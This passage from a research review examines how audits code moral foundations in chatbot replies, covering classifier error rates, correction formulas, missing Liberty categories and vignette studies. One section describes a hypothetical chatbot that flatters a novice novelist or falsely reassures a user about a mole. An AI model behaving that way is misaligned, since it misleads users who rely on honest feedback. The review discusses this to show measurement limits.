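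The texts in the row on chatbot replies are single sentences of about eight words that state a moral outright. They are a different kind of text from a 300-word answer about a landlord, even though this row looks like the most relevant one. Some of the low scores may also come from poor labels. For example, Nguyen and colleagues mention the rule "It's wrong to fight in an unjust war", which had no Fairness label although Mformer scored it high for Fairness.

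Chen and colleagues tested their prompt on real model answers that averaged about 109 words and had been labelled by crowd workers. The prompt was right 87 per cent of the time on the part of the data least like the competing classifiers' training texts. But the labels were for the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, not moral foundations, and overall accuracy doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

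Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, measured how much a classifier's performance drops when it is trained on one site and tested on another. They trained DeBERTa, a relative of RoBERTa, on labelled tweets or Reddit comments. Averaged over the five foundations, its F1 on Reddit was 0.58 when trained on Reddit and 0.49 when trained on tweets. On tweets, it was 0.74 when trained on tweets and 0.60 when trained on Reddit. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, given a simple prompt, scored 0.46 on Reddit and 0.53 on tweets. Training on the other site therefore removed most of DeBERTa's advantage over Claude.

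Getting all five labels right for the same text is even harder. In *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025) used a trained classifier called ME2-BERT to measure how 12 language models change the moral content of texts they edit. Among 80,700 texts that people had labelled with at least one foundation, the classifier's labels matched the human ones completely in 10,490, or 13 per cent. The team kept only the matching texts, along with an equal number of non-moral ones, and argued that this preserved the alignment with human judgment. That is true for the original texts, but it doesn't guarantee alignment on the edited versions, whose scores the study needed.

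### Why one model has two very different miss rates

*The Moral Gap* concludes that prompted models miss most expressions of the harder foundations, with false negative rates of 58 to 90 per cent for Loyalty and Sanctity. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, published the same year, the same two researchers conclude that models detect moral content better than people do. Models missed 19.4 per cent of cases on average in that study, while human annotators missed 52.7 per cent. However, the models had a somewhat higher false positive rate, at 16.1 per cent compared with 10.1 per cent for the annotators.

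Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4 on the same Reddit corpus, so their results are directly comparable. All figures are percentages, and those from *The Moral Gap* are for its simple prompt.

| Foundation | Missed, *The Moral Gap* | Missed, *Beyond Human Judgment* | Wrongly flagged, *The Moral Gap* | Wrongly flagged, *Beyond Human Judgment* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 31.6 | 5.3 | 19.2 | 15.2 |
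| Fairness | 49.3 | 12.3 | 20.1 | 27.2 |
| Loyalty | 53.5 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 19.5 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 16.5 | 14.4 | 17.2 |
| Sanctity | 69.5 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 9.5 |

The main difference between the two papers is how they merged the annotators' votes. *The Moral Gap* used the any-annotator rule, while *Beyond Human Judgment* weighted the votes with the Dawid–Skene model.

For Sanctity, the published rates imply that at least one annotator marked about 103 of every 1,000 comments. Sonnet 4 flagged about 31 of these and 57 others, so it missed 72. But only about 20 comments in 1,000 have a majority label for Sanctity. If the statistical model also classed about 20 as real cases, Sonnet 4 would have found 18 of them and wrongly flagged 93 other comments. Those 18 could easily be among the 31 that both Sonnet 4 and some annotator flagged. Nearly the same set of flags can therefore give a miss rate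 of about 70% when any annotator's mark counts as a real case, and about 10% when the statistical model's estimates are the standard.

The prompts also differed, and on these figures Sonnet 4 flagged somewhat more comments for Sanctity in *Beyond Human Judgment*, about 111 per 1,000 against 88 in *The Moral Gap*. That cannot explain much of the gap in miss rates, because *The Moral Gap* also tried a more elaborate prompt, with which Sonnet 4 flagged about 145 per 1,000 and still missed 60.5 per cent of Sanctity cases. The comparison is even closer for Loyalty. Sonnet 4 flagged about 22 per cent of comments both with the elaborate prompt and in *Beyond Human Judgment*, if Loyalty was as common in the latter as the majority labels suggest, but it missed 44.6 per cent of cases with the elaborate prompt and 8.7 per cent in *Beyond Human Judgment*.

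*Beyond Human Judgment* also favoured the language models by adding each one to the analysis as another annotator, so a model's own answers helped to determine what counted as correct. The effect can be large when only three or four people have read a comment. Suppose that 2 per cent of comments express Sanctity and that two of three average annotators mark a particular comment. With the published human error rates, the probability that Sanctity is present is 63 per cent. If Sonnet 4 also marks the comment, the probability rises to 94 per cent. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 13 per cent, and its answer counts as only about an eighth of a miss. A cleaner test would estimate the right answers from the human votes alone, then score the model against them.

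The any-annotator rule, by contrast, unfairly favours DeBERTa, which had thousands of training examples from which to learn how little it took for a text to count, while Sonnet 4 had only a prompt. DeBERTa's published miss rate for Sanctity, 13.1 per cent, is also hard to compare with Sonnet 4's. In the same table, DeBERTa found only 56.6 per cent of cases, so the two figures must come from different cut-offs. About 35 per cent of each coder's Sanctity flags were correct, which makes it fairer to compare the share of cases each one found. DeBERTa found 57 per cent and Sonnet 4 found 31 per cent, so the trained model did have a real advantage on the corpus it was trained on.

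In an earlier study, *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) compared six models with the Reddit annotators and found that GPT-4 did best. Skórski and Landowska object that the study's answer key relied on strict majority votes, which left out the more ambiguous comments. Prompted models score well when the test keeps only clear cases, but poorly when a single annotator's vote is enough to assign a label.

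*Beyond Human Judgment* reports one check that does not rely on the votes. An expert reviewed posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the annotators, and agreed with the models in most cases. But reviewing a model's extra flags can't reveal what the model missed, and some of the published examples are doubtful. Sonnet 4 found Authority in a comment that tells someone to report a stolen cat to the police. It also found all five foundations in a complaint about an indiscreet therapist, and its reason for including Sanctity was that the writer treats confidentiality as sacred. If it coded chatbot outputs the same way, it would probably find Authority whenever a chatbot suggests calling a doctor.

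Newer models are not always better coders. On the news collection, GPT-5 mini's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on texts with and without the foundation) was 62 to 66 per cent for Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity, about the same as the average human annotator's. Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick scored between 72 and 85 per cent. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) tested later models on a related task, judging ethical cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority human verdict 88 to 89 per cent of the time, but differed from people in the moral grounds they selected. Coding foundations means identifying moral grounds, so high agreement on verdicts is weak evidence that a model can do it.

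### What error rates do to an audit

Suppose a foundation is present in 50 of 1,000 replies, and the coder has the average error rates from *Beyond Human Judgment*. The coder will correctly flag 40 of the 50 and wrongly flag 153 of the other 950. The audit will report the foundation in 19 per cent of replies when the true share is 5 per cent, and about a fifth of the flags will be correct. The share of correct flags would be no higher with the error rates of a single average human annotator.

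Like dictionaries, the coder also makes differences between chatbots look smaller than they are. If a second chatbot expresses the foundation in 10 per cent of its replies, twice as often as the first, the coder will flag 23 per cent of the second chatbot's replies.

The correction for dictionary scores works for any coder with known error rates. It subtracts the false positive rate from the flagged share, then divides by 1 minus both error rates. Here it gives (0.193 − 0.161) ÷ (1 − 0.194 − 0.161), or 5 per cent. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper on medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied a similar correction to a model that flagged signs of substance misuse in 12.8 per cent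 of British police incident logs. Adjusting for errors that human reviewers had found lowered the estimate to 5.0 per cent.

The error rates in the formula must come from the kind of text under study. Sonnet 4's false positive rate for Care was 15.2 per cent on Reddit comments and 35.8 per cent on tweets. Suppose its false positive rate on a chatbot's replies is the same as on tweets, but the auditor corrects the results with the Reddit rates. The corrected estimate of the share of replies expressing Care would be 26 per cent even if none of them did.

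The auditor must also know the false positive rate precisely. Suppose people have checked 200 replies that lack the foundation, and the coder wrongly flags about 16 per cent of them. Chance alone could easily put that estimate five points off. If 19.3 per cent of all replies are flagged, the formula gives a true share of 12 per cent with a false positive rate of 11 per cent, and a share below zero with a rate of 21 per cent. Even with 2,000 such replies checked, the corrected share would range from about 3 to 7 per cent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) makes the same point about content moderation, where measuring a rare violation requires people to check many harmless posts.

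*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labelled texts for each of the two conditions it compared. These were too few to establish the direction of the difference between the conditions, which after correction could have been anything from −15 to +20 percentage points.

For a rare foundation, a coder that misses more cases can be the better choice if it wrongly flags fewer replies. In the example above, a coder that misses half the cases but wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the other replies would report the foundation in 4.4 per cent of replies without any correction, and more than half its flags would be right. Its F1 would also be higher, so an auditor choosing by F1 would pick it, but one choosing by balanced accuracy would not, because that measure gives the 50 replies with the foundation as much weight as the 950 without it.

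### When a model codes another model's text

A language model may make different errors when it codes its own replies, or those of a closely related model, than when it codes other text. The best-known worry is that models tend to rate their own writing too highly. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) tried to avoid this bias by using GPT-4o to code moral advice from 17 other models. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 88. The task was to judge whether the advice favoured a given action, which is probably easier than identifying a moral frame.

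Blind spots are harder to detect when related models share them. Suppose a developer trains a family of models to end every answer about health with "please speak to a professional". A coder from that family may leave the phrase unlabelled as standard wording, although some readers would see it as an appeal to authority. Using three related models as coders would produce high agreement, but all three would make the same omission.

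Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) took more precautions than most in *AuAu*, an audit of authoritarian attitudes in 17 models. For open answers to questionnaire statements, they used coders from three developers, in the United States, the United Arab Emirates and China, and counted an answer as authoritarian only if all three agreed. They then corrected the results using error rates from model answers that people had labelled. The corrected estimates had wide intervals, such as 34 to 100 per cent around an estimate of 52 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models related to two of the coders, Google's Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, were also being audited, so using several developers did not fully separate the coders from the models they coded.

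The clearest test of whether judges are less accurate on answers from a model in their own family uses exam questions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two models, Gemma 4 and Mistral Large, judge whether answers by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 were correct. He summarised each judge's accuracy as 1 minus both error rates, which is the denominator of the correction formula. A perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one 0. On biology questions, Gemma 4 scored 0.53 for Qwen's answers and only 0.18 for Gemma 3's. Mistral Large, which is unrelated to Gemma 3, showed much the same gap, 0.38 against 0.09. Something about Gemma 3's biology answers made them hard for both judges, but with Gemma 4 as the only judge, the gap could easily have been attributed to the family connection.

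Applying one set of error rates to different chatbots is as risky with these coders as it is with dictionaries. When Fiedler did this for the biology results, the comparison could favour the wrong model with high confidence. An auditor could adapt his design to moral foundations by having people label replies from two chatbots, then comparing the errors that a coder related to one of the chatbots and an unrelated coder make on each set of replies.

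This only works if the human labels are independent of the models. Islam and Goldwasser (2025), in *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?*, showed annotators a model's label and explanation and asked them to accept or correct the label. One post said Fox News hosts were following strict COVID rules while telling viewers that masks were a liberal plot. The model labelled it Fairness, citing the hosts' hypocrisy. An annotator who would otherwise have chosen Care, because of the danger to viewers, might well accept the model's label. The procedure made annotation easier, but labels collected this way cannot show what the model misses.

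Annotators may also consult a chatbot without telling anyone. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked people in 14 countries to write the moral of a story and told them not to use AI. They still discarded about 12 per cent of the answers for being too similar to what language models had written. Some of those people may have thought of the same moral themselves, so the true rate of cheating is unknown. An auditor can reduce the risk by supervising annotators and withholding every model's labels from them until they have finished.

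## Liberty and other values the categories handle badly

Even an error-free coder can find only the concerns on its list. Suppose a widow of 70 asks a chatbot whether to sell her house and buy a camper van, and it replies, "Your sons may hate the idea, but you're a grown woman and they don't get to run your life." Most readers would see an appeal to her freedom. None of the five original foundations covers freedom, so the coder must either record no moral appeal or file the reply under a foundation that fits poorly.

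### How Liberty joined the theory

The theory's questionnaires did not originally measure liberty. Libertarians who took them objected that their core value was missing, as Iyer, Koleva and colleagues (2012) recount in *Understanding Libertarian Morality*. The team wrote 11 questions about liberty and put them to 3,732 visitors to a research website. The answers fell into two groups with a weak correlation of 0.27. One group concerned economic liberty, such as the right to enjoy money made in business, and the other concerned lifestyle liberty, which means living as one chooses while leaving others equally free.

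| Group | Lifestyle liberty | Economic liberty | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarians | 4.47 | 4.27 | 4.37 |
| Conservatives | 3.51 | 3.88 | 3.70 |
| Liberals | 3.89 | 2.32 | 3.11 |

Liberals cared more than conservatives about lifestyle liberty and far less about economic liberty. A single Liberty score would hide the first difference and make liberals appear to care less about liberty in general.

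Iyer and colleagues also found that libertarians scored relatively low on all five original foundations, though they care a great deal about liberty, which the questionnaire left out. Anyone who saw only those five scores might wrongly conclude that libertarians have weak moral concerns, and an auditor could make the same mistake about a chatbot.

Haidt's 2012 book describes Liberty as a response to domination by the powerful, which differs somewhat from what libertarians were asking for. The Moral Foundations Vignettes follow the book's version, with scenarios such as a man forcing his wife to change her religion. When the designers tested 17 Liberty scenarios on people, the ones that grouped together most clearly all involved parents controlling children or men controlling wives and girlfriends. Scenarios about bosses and teachers did not group strongly with them. Conservatives tended to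 judge the Liberty violations slightly less harshly than liberals did, although conservatives care more about economic liberty. An auditor who reports a Liberty score therefore needs to say which kind of liberty it measures.

The original MFD came out before Liberty joined the theory. Araque, Gatti and Kalimeri (2022) explain in *LibertyMFD* that later lists such as the eMFD grew out of words already linked to the foundations, and Liberty had no such words. The Twitter corpus also covers only the original five foundations. The Reddit corpus omits Liberty because it follows the theory's 2023 revision, which also omits it. In 2024 the theory's founders still classed Liberty as a candidate foundation, along with honour and ownership.

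A dictionary with no Liberty category can code an appeal to freedom as Authority, which is nearly the opposite. MFD 2.0 lists "refuses" under Authority, so "It's up to her if she refuses the operation" counts toward that category.

### A word list for Liberty

Araque and colleagues built LibertyMFD on the assumption that libertarians use more liberty words than other people. They collected about 14,300 articles from *Reason*, an American libertarian magazine, and 5,584 news round-ups from AllSides, a website that presents left, right and centre coverage of the same stories. They tried two methods and preferred the one that scores a word by where it is more common. In simplified form:

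*Liberty score = rate in Reason ÷ (rate in Reason + rate in AllSides)*

If a word made up 6 of every 100,000 words in *Reason* and 2 of every 100,000 in AllSides, its score would be 6 ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.75.

The method picks up any difference between the two sources, not only liberty. The *Reason* articles average 1,235 words and go back to 1968, while the AllSides items average 71 words and start in 2013. The highest-scoring words include "coercion", but also "graduate", "scientists" and "advice", and the lowest-scoring include "citizens" and "refuse". "Take the scientists' advice" therefore contains two strong Liberty words, while "You can refuse" contains one of the weakest. The high score for "advice" is a particular problem when auditing chatbots, because they give advice so often.

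The list was very good at telling the two sources apart, but so were plain word counts. In a harder test, Araque and colleagues used 1,576 Facebook comments about vaccination that people had labelled for Liberty. They averaged the F1 scores for comments with and without Liberty. The list alone scored 0.45, while giving every comment the more common label would have scored 0.47. A classifier trained on the comments with the list's scores as input reached 0.78, and one trained on plain words reached 0.76, a difference well within the variation between test runs.

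Two years later, Araque, Consoli and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Lexicon for the Moral Foundation of Liberty*, added Liberty labels to about 8,700 tweets from the Twitter corpus and built a successor lexicon. Nine crowd workers rated each tweet on a scale from "Liberal" to "Oppressive". That wording is risky for tweets about an American election, because many Americans would take "liberal" to mean left-wing. By these ratings, only 18 per cent of the tweets were neutral.

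The team then tested the new list on equal numbers of neutral and non-neutral tweets, where guessing would score about 0.50. A classifier using their recommended combined list scored 0.52 on tweets about Black Lives Matter and 0.51 on election tweets. A classifier using plain words did no better, so the labels may be as much at fault as the list. The 2022 paper reports that 11 per cent of the vaccination comments express liberty or oppression, while the 2024 paper reports 89 per cent for what appears to be the same set.

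Neither list is good enough to measure Liberty in chatbot replies. An auditor would do better to write a definition, have people label a sample of replies, and test a prompted model against their labels.

### Freedom, politeness and topic

Liberty is difficult to define because choice comes up so often in chatbot replies. One workable rule counts a reply as a Liberty appeal when it presents someone's freedom from another's control as a reason for doing or believing something.

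By this rule, "It's your decision" may or may not count as an appeal to Liberty. At the end of a comparison of two kinds of knee surgery, it politely hands the question back to the user and perhaps helps protect the developer from blame. But if the user has said that her husband booked the operation without asking her, the same words support her against him and appeal to Liberty. An annotator who sees only the reply cannot tell which meaning applies.

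Annotators can also mislabel a refusal as oppression if they code its effect on the user rather than what it says. Suppose a man asks how to read his wife's messages without her knowing, and the chatbot replies, "I can't help with that." The refusal limits what he can do, and he may resent it, but it contains no moral appeal. If the chatbot adds, "She's entitled to talk to her friends without you listening in," the reply does appeal to Liberty, on the wife's behalf.

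If a chatbot warns a user that "This app sends your location to your employer every ten minutes", the reply is about surveillance. It becomes a Liberty appeal if the chatbot adds that what the user does after work is none of the employer's business. Some annotators will infer that objection from the warning alone, since people seldom warn each other about things they consider harmless. The definition of Liberty should settle such cases in advance, for example by requiring the reply to state the objection.

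A Liberty word list that included "free" would count every "Feel free to ask", even though the phrase is only ever a courtesy, just as stock safety notices add to a model's Care score.

### Two kinds of fairness

Fairness has a category, but it combines equal outcomes and rewards for merit, two concerns that often conflict. Atari and colleagues separated them as Equality and Proportionality in their 2023 questionnaire, MFQ-2. It has 36 statements, six for each foundation, which they selected from an initial 116 using data from 25 populations.

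Equality and Proportionality seem to be separate concerns, since scores on the two were only weakly correlated. Among 3,902 people in 19 countries, the average correlation was 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. In a further study, mostly of Americans, support for redistributing income had a correlation of 0.56 with Equality and −0.10 with Proportionality. Across the 19 countries, Equality was associated with left-wing views and Proportionality with right-wing ones.

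People who scored high on either Equality or Proportionality tended to agree that merit should decide who gets what (correlations of 0.42 and 0.50, respectively), so the two are not simply opposites. The old Fairness score was related to both, somewhat more closely to Equality, which may partly explain why liberals scored higher on Fairness.

A merged Fairness score can hide a clear disagreement. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 questions about inheritance tax, and each appeals to Fairness in 30 replies. One mostly argues that no child should start life with a fortune while others start with nothing. The other mostly argues that people who worked for their money deserve to decide what happens to it. Both score 30 per cent on Fairness. The same could happen with questions about whether a firm should reserve jobs for applicants from poor districts, if one chatbot argues for giving everyone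 an equal chance and the other argues for hiring whoever has the best record.

Splitting the category would reveal these differences in moral frame, but the auditor would still have to code stance separately. For example, a reply can defend higher taxes on the rich by appealing to Proportionality and arguing that those who gain most from roads and courts should pay most towards them.

Equality and Proportionality also cover different things in different instruments. All six Equality statements in MFQ-2 concern money, resources or shared rewards. For the Reddit corpus, Trager and colleagues define Equality more broadly, counting discrimination and prejudice as violations of it, and put corruption and nepotism under Proportionality. Under their definitions, a reply about an applicant who lost a job because of her race belongs to Equality, but it would belong to Proportionality if she lost the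 job to the manager's nephew. In MFQ-2, however, someone who strongly opposes racial discrimination but accepts differences in income could score low on Equality.

Some appeals to fairness don't clearly fit either label. Atari and colleagues found that one draft statement for MFQ-2, that laws should above all ensure fair treatment for everyone, did not clearly belong to either foundation. Chatbots often write in such general terms. Anyone training a classifier on the Twitter, Reddit and news collections together also has to merge the two labels back into one, because only the Reddit corpus separates them.

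The revision also affects the division between individualizing and binding foundations. In a sample of 515 Americans, Equality grouped with Care, but Proportionality grouped with Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity. In 16 of the 19 other countries, the foundations did not divide into two groups. An auditor who adds Care and Fairness to get an individualizing score may therefore be including appeals to merit that fit better with the binding foundations among Americans.

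### Morality as Cooperation

Morality as Cooperation is a rival theory that starts from the problems people face when they live and work together. It has seven categories: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting others' property. Its dictionary, the eMACD from Malik and colleagues, beat the eMFD and other lists in most of ten tests. The texts included news, journal entries, presidential speeches, social media posts and films, according to *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* (2025).

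The results are good evidence for the dictionary but weaker evidence for the theory. The eMACD may have outperformed the eMFD because its annotations were better, and the eMFD is a fairly weak baseline. None of the five kinds of text is much like a chatbot's answer to a personal question. Still, the theory's categories seem to capture something useful, since Fu and Rizoiu's moral foundations classifier did worse on debate arguments without the eMACD's scores.

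Switching to Morality as Cooperation would solve some problems and create others. "He took your bicycle without asking, so you can take it back" fits that theory's property category easily but has no obvious place among the five original moral foundations. The warning that an elderly father could kill a child at a crossing is hard to place in Morality as Cooperation, which has no general category for harm to strangers. The theory also has no category for personal freedom.

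### Values that models mention most

Researchers can also build the list of values from the outputs themselves. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, using 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole. They collected 51,776 human judgments with the reasons people gave, and had ten language models, since replaced by newer generations, produce the same number of judgments for each dilemma. Another model extracted 3,783 different value expressions from all the explanations. Software grouped the expressions, GPT-4o-mini named and tidied the groups, and five people revised the result into a list of 60 values.

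The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of all their value mentions, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's ten most common. Nine values are on both lists. The last column of the table gives the foundation closest to each value, but the matching is rough and other coders might dispute it.

| Value | Models (%) | People (%) | Closest foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3 | 5.5 | Liberty |
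| Care | 12.7 | 3.9 | Care |
| Well-being | 10.9 | 2.2 | Care |
| Respect | 7.8 | 4.2 | unclear |
| Compassion | 6.6 | 4.5 | Care |
| Harmony | 5.9 | 3.8 | unclear |
| Honesty | 4.7 | 3.5 | Fairness, loosely |
| Integrity | 3.9 | 3.3 | Fairness, loosely |
| Justice | 3.6 | 2.2 | Fairness |
| Responsibility | 3.2 | not in top ten | unclear |
| Freedom | not in top ten | 2.1 | Liberty |

The models' most common value by far was autonomy, and the three main dictionaries have no category for it. Autonomy, respect, harmony and responsibility together make up 39 per cent of the models' value mentions. A coder using the five original foundations would miss these mentions or force them into one of the five. Word lists would probably put "respect" under Authority, although in advice about friends and partners it usually means treating someone as an equal.

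Russo and colleagues conclude that models rely on a narrower set of values than people do. Their data support this for groups of people, but not for individuals. Each dilemma drew replies from an average of about 42 people, who will naturally mention more values between them than one model asked 42 times. Any one of those people might mention a narrower range of values than the model. The models also judged rewritten versions of the posts, without the forum's usual framing, while the people had replied to the originals.

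The difference is smaller within single dilemmas, where people averaged 0.57 and the models 0.46 on a measure of diversity. The measure is 0 when every mention is of the same value and rises towards 1 as mentions spread evenly across values.

Building a list of values from the text avoids committing to a theory in advance, but the list still depends on which expressions its makers treat as the same value. If they had merged care, compassion and well-being into one value, it would have made up 30 per cent of the models' mentions, more than autonomy.

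### Honesty, accuracy and doubt

Zangari and colleagues list honesty and integrity among the virtues of Fairness, which makes sense when lying is a form of cheating. For example, Fairness is a reasonable label when a chatbot tells a user not to invent a job reference because the employer would be hiring on false information.

The moral foundations fit much less well when the chatbot's own truthfulness is involved. Suppose a user sends a photograph of a mole and asks if it is cancer. One chatbot replies, "I can't tell from a photo, and I could easily be wrong." Another replies, "That looks harmless, so don't worry." Many people would say the most important moral difference is that the first admits uncertainty while the second claims knowledge it does not have, but no foundation covers this difference. If a coder finds any foundation, it will probably be Care in the second reply, because that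 reply comforts the user.

The same thing can happen when a user asks for an opinion on a first novel. "You've poured your heart into this and it shows" sounds kind, while "The first hundred pages have no plot" sounds harsh, even if it saves the writer a year of rejections. A moral foundations profile could show the flattering model as more caring without showing that it is less honest.

Adding an Honesty category would help only in part, because a model can be truthful without mentioning truth. The mentions of honesty in the table above, 4.7 per cent of the models' value mentions, come from explanations of whether someone else behaved well. No method of coding moral vocabulary can show whether a model is honest or accurate, which requires comparing its statements with the facts, or whether it admits uncertainty at the right times, which requires checking how often it is wrong when it sounds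 sure.

### What a fixed list is good for

A list of values built from one set of outputs has a serious drawback. Nobody else has used it, so if each audit derived its own list, no two audits would be comparable. The original MFQ has appeared in hundreds of studies across dozens of cultures, according to Atari and colleagues. An auditor who keeps to its categories can relate a model's profile to decades of research on people and compare this year's model with next year's.

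This is a good argument for using the same list every time, but any stable list would allow comparisons between models. The argument for this particular list depends on the human data, which are mostly questionnaire answers. These can be compared with a model's questionnaire answers, but not directly with the share of its replies that a classifier labels Care.

The list of foundations has also changed, so older Fairness scores have no exact equivalent in MFQ-2. The new version improves on the original, explaining an average of 37 per cent of the variation in 30 related measures, such as empathy and religiosity, compared with 30 per cent. But people in different countries responded to its Sanctity statements so differently that the researchers advised caution when comparing national averages.

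Russo and colleagues instead applied one list of values to both people's and models' explanations of the same dilemmas. This takes more work than looking up published averages for people, but it makes the human and model results much more comparable.

An auditor can keep the foundations and still find out what they miss by having annotators use the standard categories, with Liberty added and Fairness split, and write down any other value that a reply appeals to. The auditor can then report what share of moral appeals fell outside the five original foundations. A five-foundation profile is a fair summary of the model's moral language if that share is 5 per cent, but it leaves out too much to be reported alone if the share is near the 39 per cent found in the models' explanations of the Reddit dilemmas.

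## What audits of language models have found, and whether different measures agree

Most audits of moral foundations in language models collect ratings, and only a few also code the text that accompanies them. If different measures produced similar profiles of a model, an auditor could have some confidence in each measure. The results so far agree on some points but conflict on others, including whether models place more or less weight than people do on Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity.

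### A rating and a reason for every vignette

Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, collected ratings and text from the same models. They gave 90 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes to versions of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since replaced. Each model rated every vignette from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong) and justified the rating in one sentence. The models went through the set five times each, in a different order each time, and produced 2,700 ratings and as many sentences in total.

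All six models rated violations of Care and Fairness as more severe than violations of the binding foundations. The gap ranged from 0.53 points for Grok 3 to 0.93 for Claude. On average, Fairness violations were rated highest, at 2.86, and Loyalty violations lowest, at 1.50. The team did not compare these ratings with people's, so the gap may partly reflect how serious the violations in the vignettes were. For example, an athlete who wins a marathon by taking a shortcut has arguably done something worse than an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year.

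The team measured stability with an intraclass correlation (ICC). The ICC is 1 if the differences between vignettes' ratings are the same in every round, and close to 0 if a vignette's rating in one round doesn't help predict its rating in the next. Across all vignettes, it ranged from 0.51 for Gemini to 0.77 for GPT-4. The ICCs for single foundations varied much more.

| Foundation | Average ICC of the six models | Lowest | Highest |
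|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctity | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Fairness | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Care | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Liberty | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Authority | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Loyalty | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

Gemini had the lowest figure for every foundation, and its Loyalty ratings in one round barely predicted those in the next.

Oliver and colleagues describe the profiles as mostly stable. They also report Cronbach's alpha, which looks much better at 0.84 to 0.94 for the six models. But alpha adds no new information here. It describes the reliability of an average over all five rounds, and it follows directly from the ICC:

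*Alpha = 5 × ICC ÷ (1 + 4 × ICC)*

For Gemini, this gives (5 × 0.505) ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.505) = 0.84. The ICC is more relevant because a user gets one answer, not the average of five.

The models' Loyalty profiles may have been stable despite the low ICC for Loyalty, because the ICC also depends on how much the vignettes differ from one another. If a model rates almost every Loyalty vignette 1 and occasionally gives a 2, its ICC will be low even though its Loyalty average hardly changes. An auditor who reports averages needs to know how much those averages changed between rounds, which the ICC does not measure.

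The setup may also have encouraged stability. The opening prompt told each model that its responses should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning, and all five rounds took place within five hours.

### Coding the reasons

The one-sentence justifications are closer to the kind of text that an audit codes. Oliver and colleagues coded them in three ways and counted a label as correct if it matched the foundation that the vignette was designed to violate. A keyword list was correct for 56.0 per cent of the sentences. The eMFD, used to pick the foundation with the highest mean weight, was correct for 56.7 per cent, although it has no Liberty category and so could not label any Liberty vignette correctly. A combined method was correct for 88.1 per cent.

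The combined method had an unfair advantage because it used the intended answers. It first set aside 1,903 "easy" sentences whose keyword label already matched the intended foundation and kept those labels, so all 1,903 were correct by definition. A naive Bayes classifier then learned from these sentences and labelled the other 797, choosing each label based on the words that were common under it in the training examples. The overall accuracy of 88.1 per cent means about 2,379 correct labels, so the classifier was right for about 476 of the 797, or 60 per cent.

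These figures are also slightly inconsistent. If the keyword list was right for 56.0 per cent of sentences, there should have been 1,512 easy cases, not 1,903. The team elsewhere describes applying keywords, then eMFD, then the classifier, so the 1,903 may be the sentences that at least one of the word lists got right. With only 1,512 easy cases, the classifier would have been right for 73 per cent of the rest. Either way, nobody could use this method on ordinary chatbot replies, because they have no intended foundation to sort them by.

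The results for each foundation are also contradictory. In one set, the combined method found between 88.8 per cent (Liberty) and 94.2 per cent (Fairness) of each foundation's sentences. In another, it found an average of 46 per cent for Loyalty and 32 per cent for Sanctity, and its overall accuracy ranged from 61.8 to 76.4 per cent depending on the model. Oliver and colleagues attribute the difference to small errors accumulating across the six foundations. But each sentence has exactly one intended foundation, so overall accuracy is a weighted average of the six rates and cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Even an overall accuracy of 88.1 per cent is slightly too low for the first set, where the lowest rate is 88.8 per cent. The six models' overall accuracies average 69 per cent, which may be closer to how well the coding worked.

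Even if the arithmetic were correct, a vignette's intended foundation might not be the right label for a justification. In one vignette, meant to show a violation of Authority, a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after her curfew. If a model explained its rating with "She could get hurt driving alone at night," a careful annotator would code that as Care, and the study would count the label as an error. But an auditor would particularly want to know that the model gave a Care reason in an Authority case.

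This may have happened often with Sanctity, if the second set of results is correct. The models rated Sanctity violations more consistently than any other kind, but the coder found Sanctity in only a third of the reasons. Someone would have to read the reasons to tell whether the models condemned disgusting acts because of health risks or lack of consent, or whether the coder failed to recognise the language of disgust.

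A coder can also match the intended foundation without detecting a moral appeal. "She disobeyed her father and took the car" mostly repeats the vignette, but its vocabulary points to Authority. Each vignette produced 30 sentences, five from each model, so the classifier may have learned from easy sentences about the girl and her father, then recognised the same story in the hard ones. A better test would have people code the justifications without knowing what each vignette was designed to violate, then compare the coder's results with theirs.

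### An eleven-part profile of longer replies

In *Mapping Moral Reasoning in LLMs*, Mahajan (2025) scored whole replies from three open models (QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 32B and Gemma 3 27B), which answered three dilemmas ten times each. The dilemmas were about revealing that someone has a contagious disease, reporting an employer's safety violations, and admitting bias in a hiring system while protecting its trade secrets.

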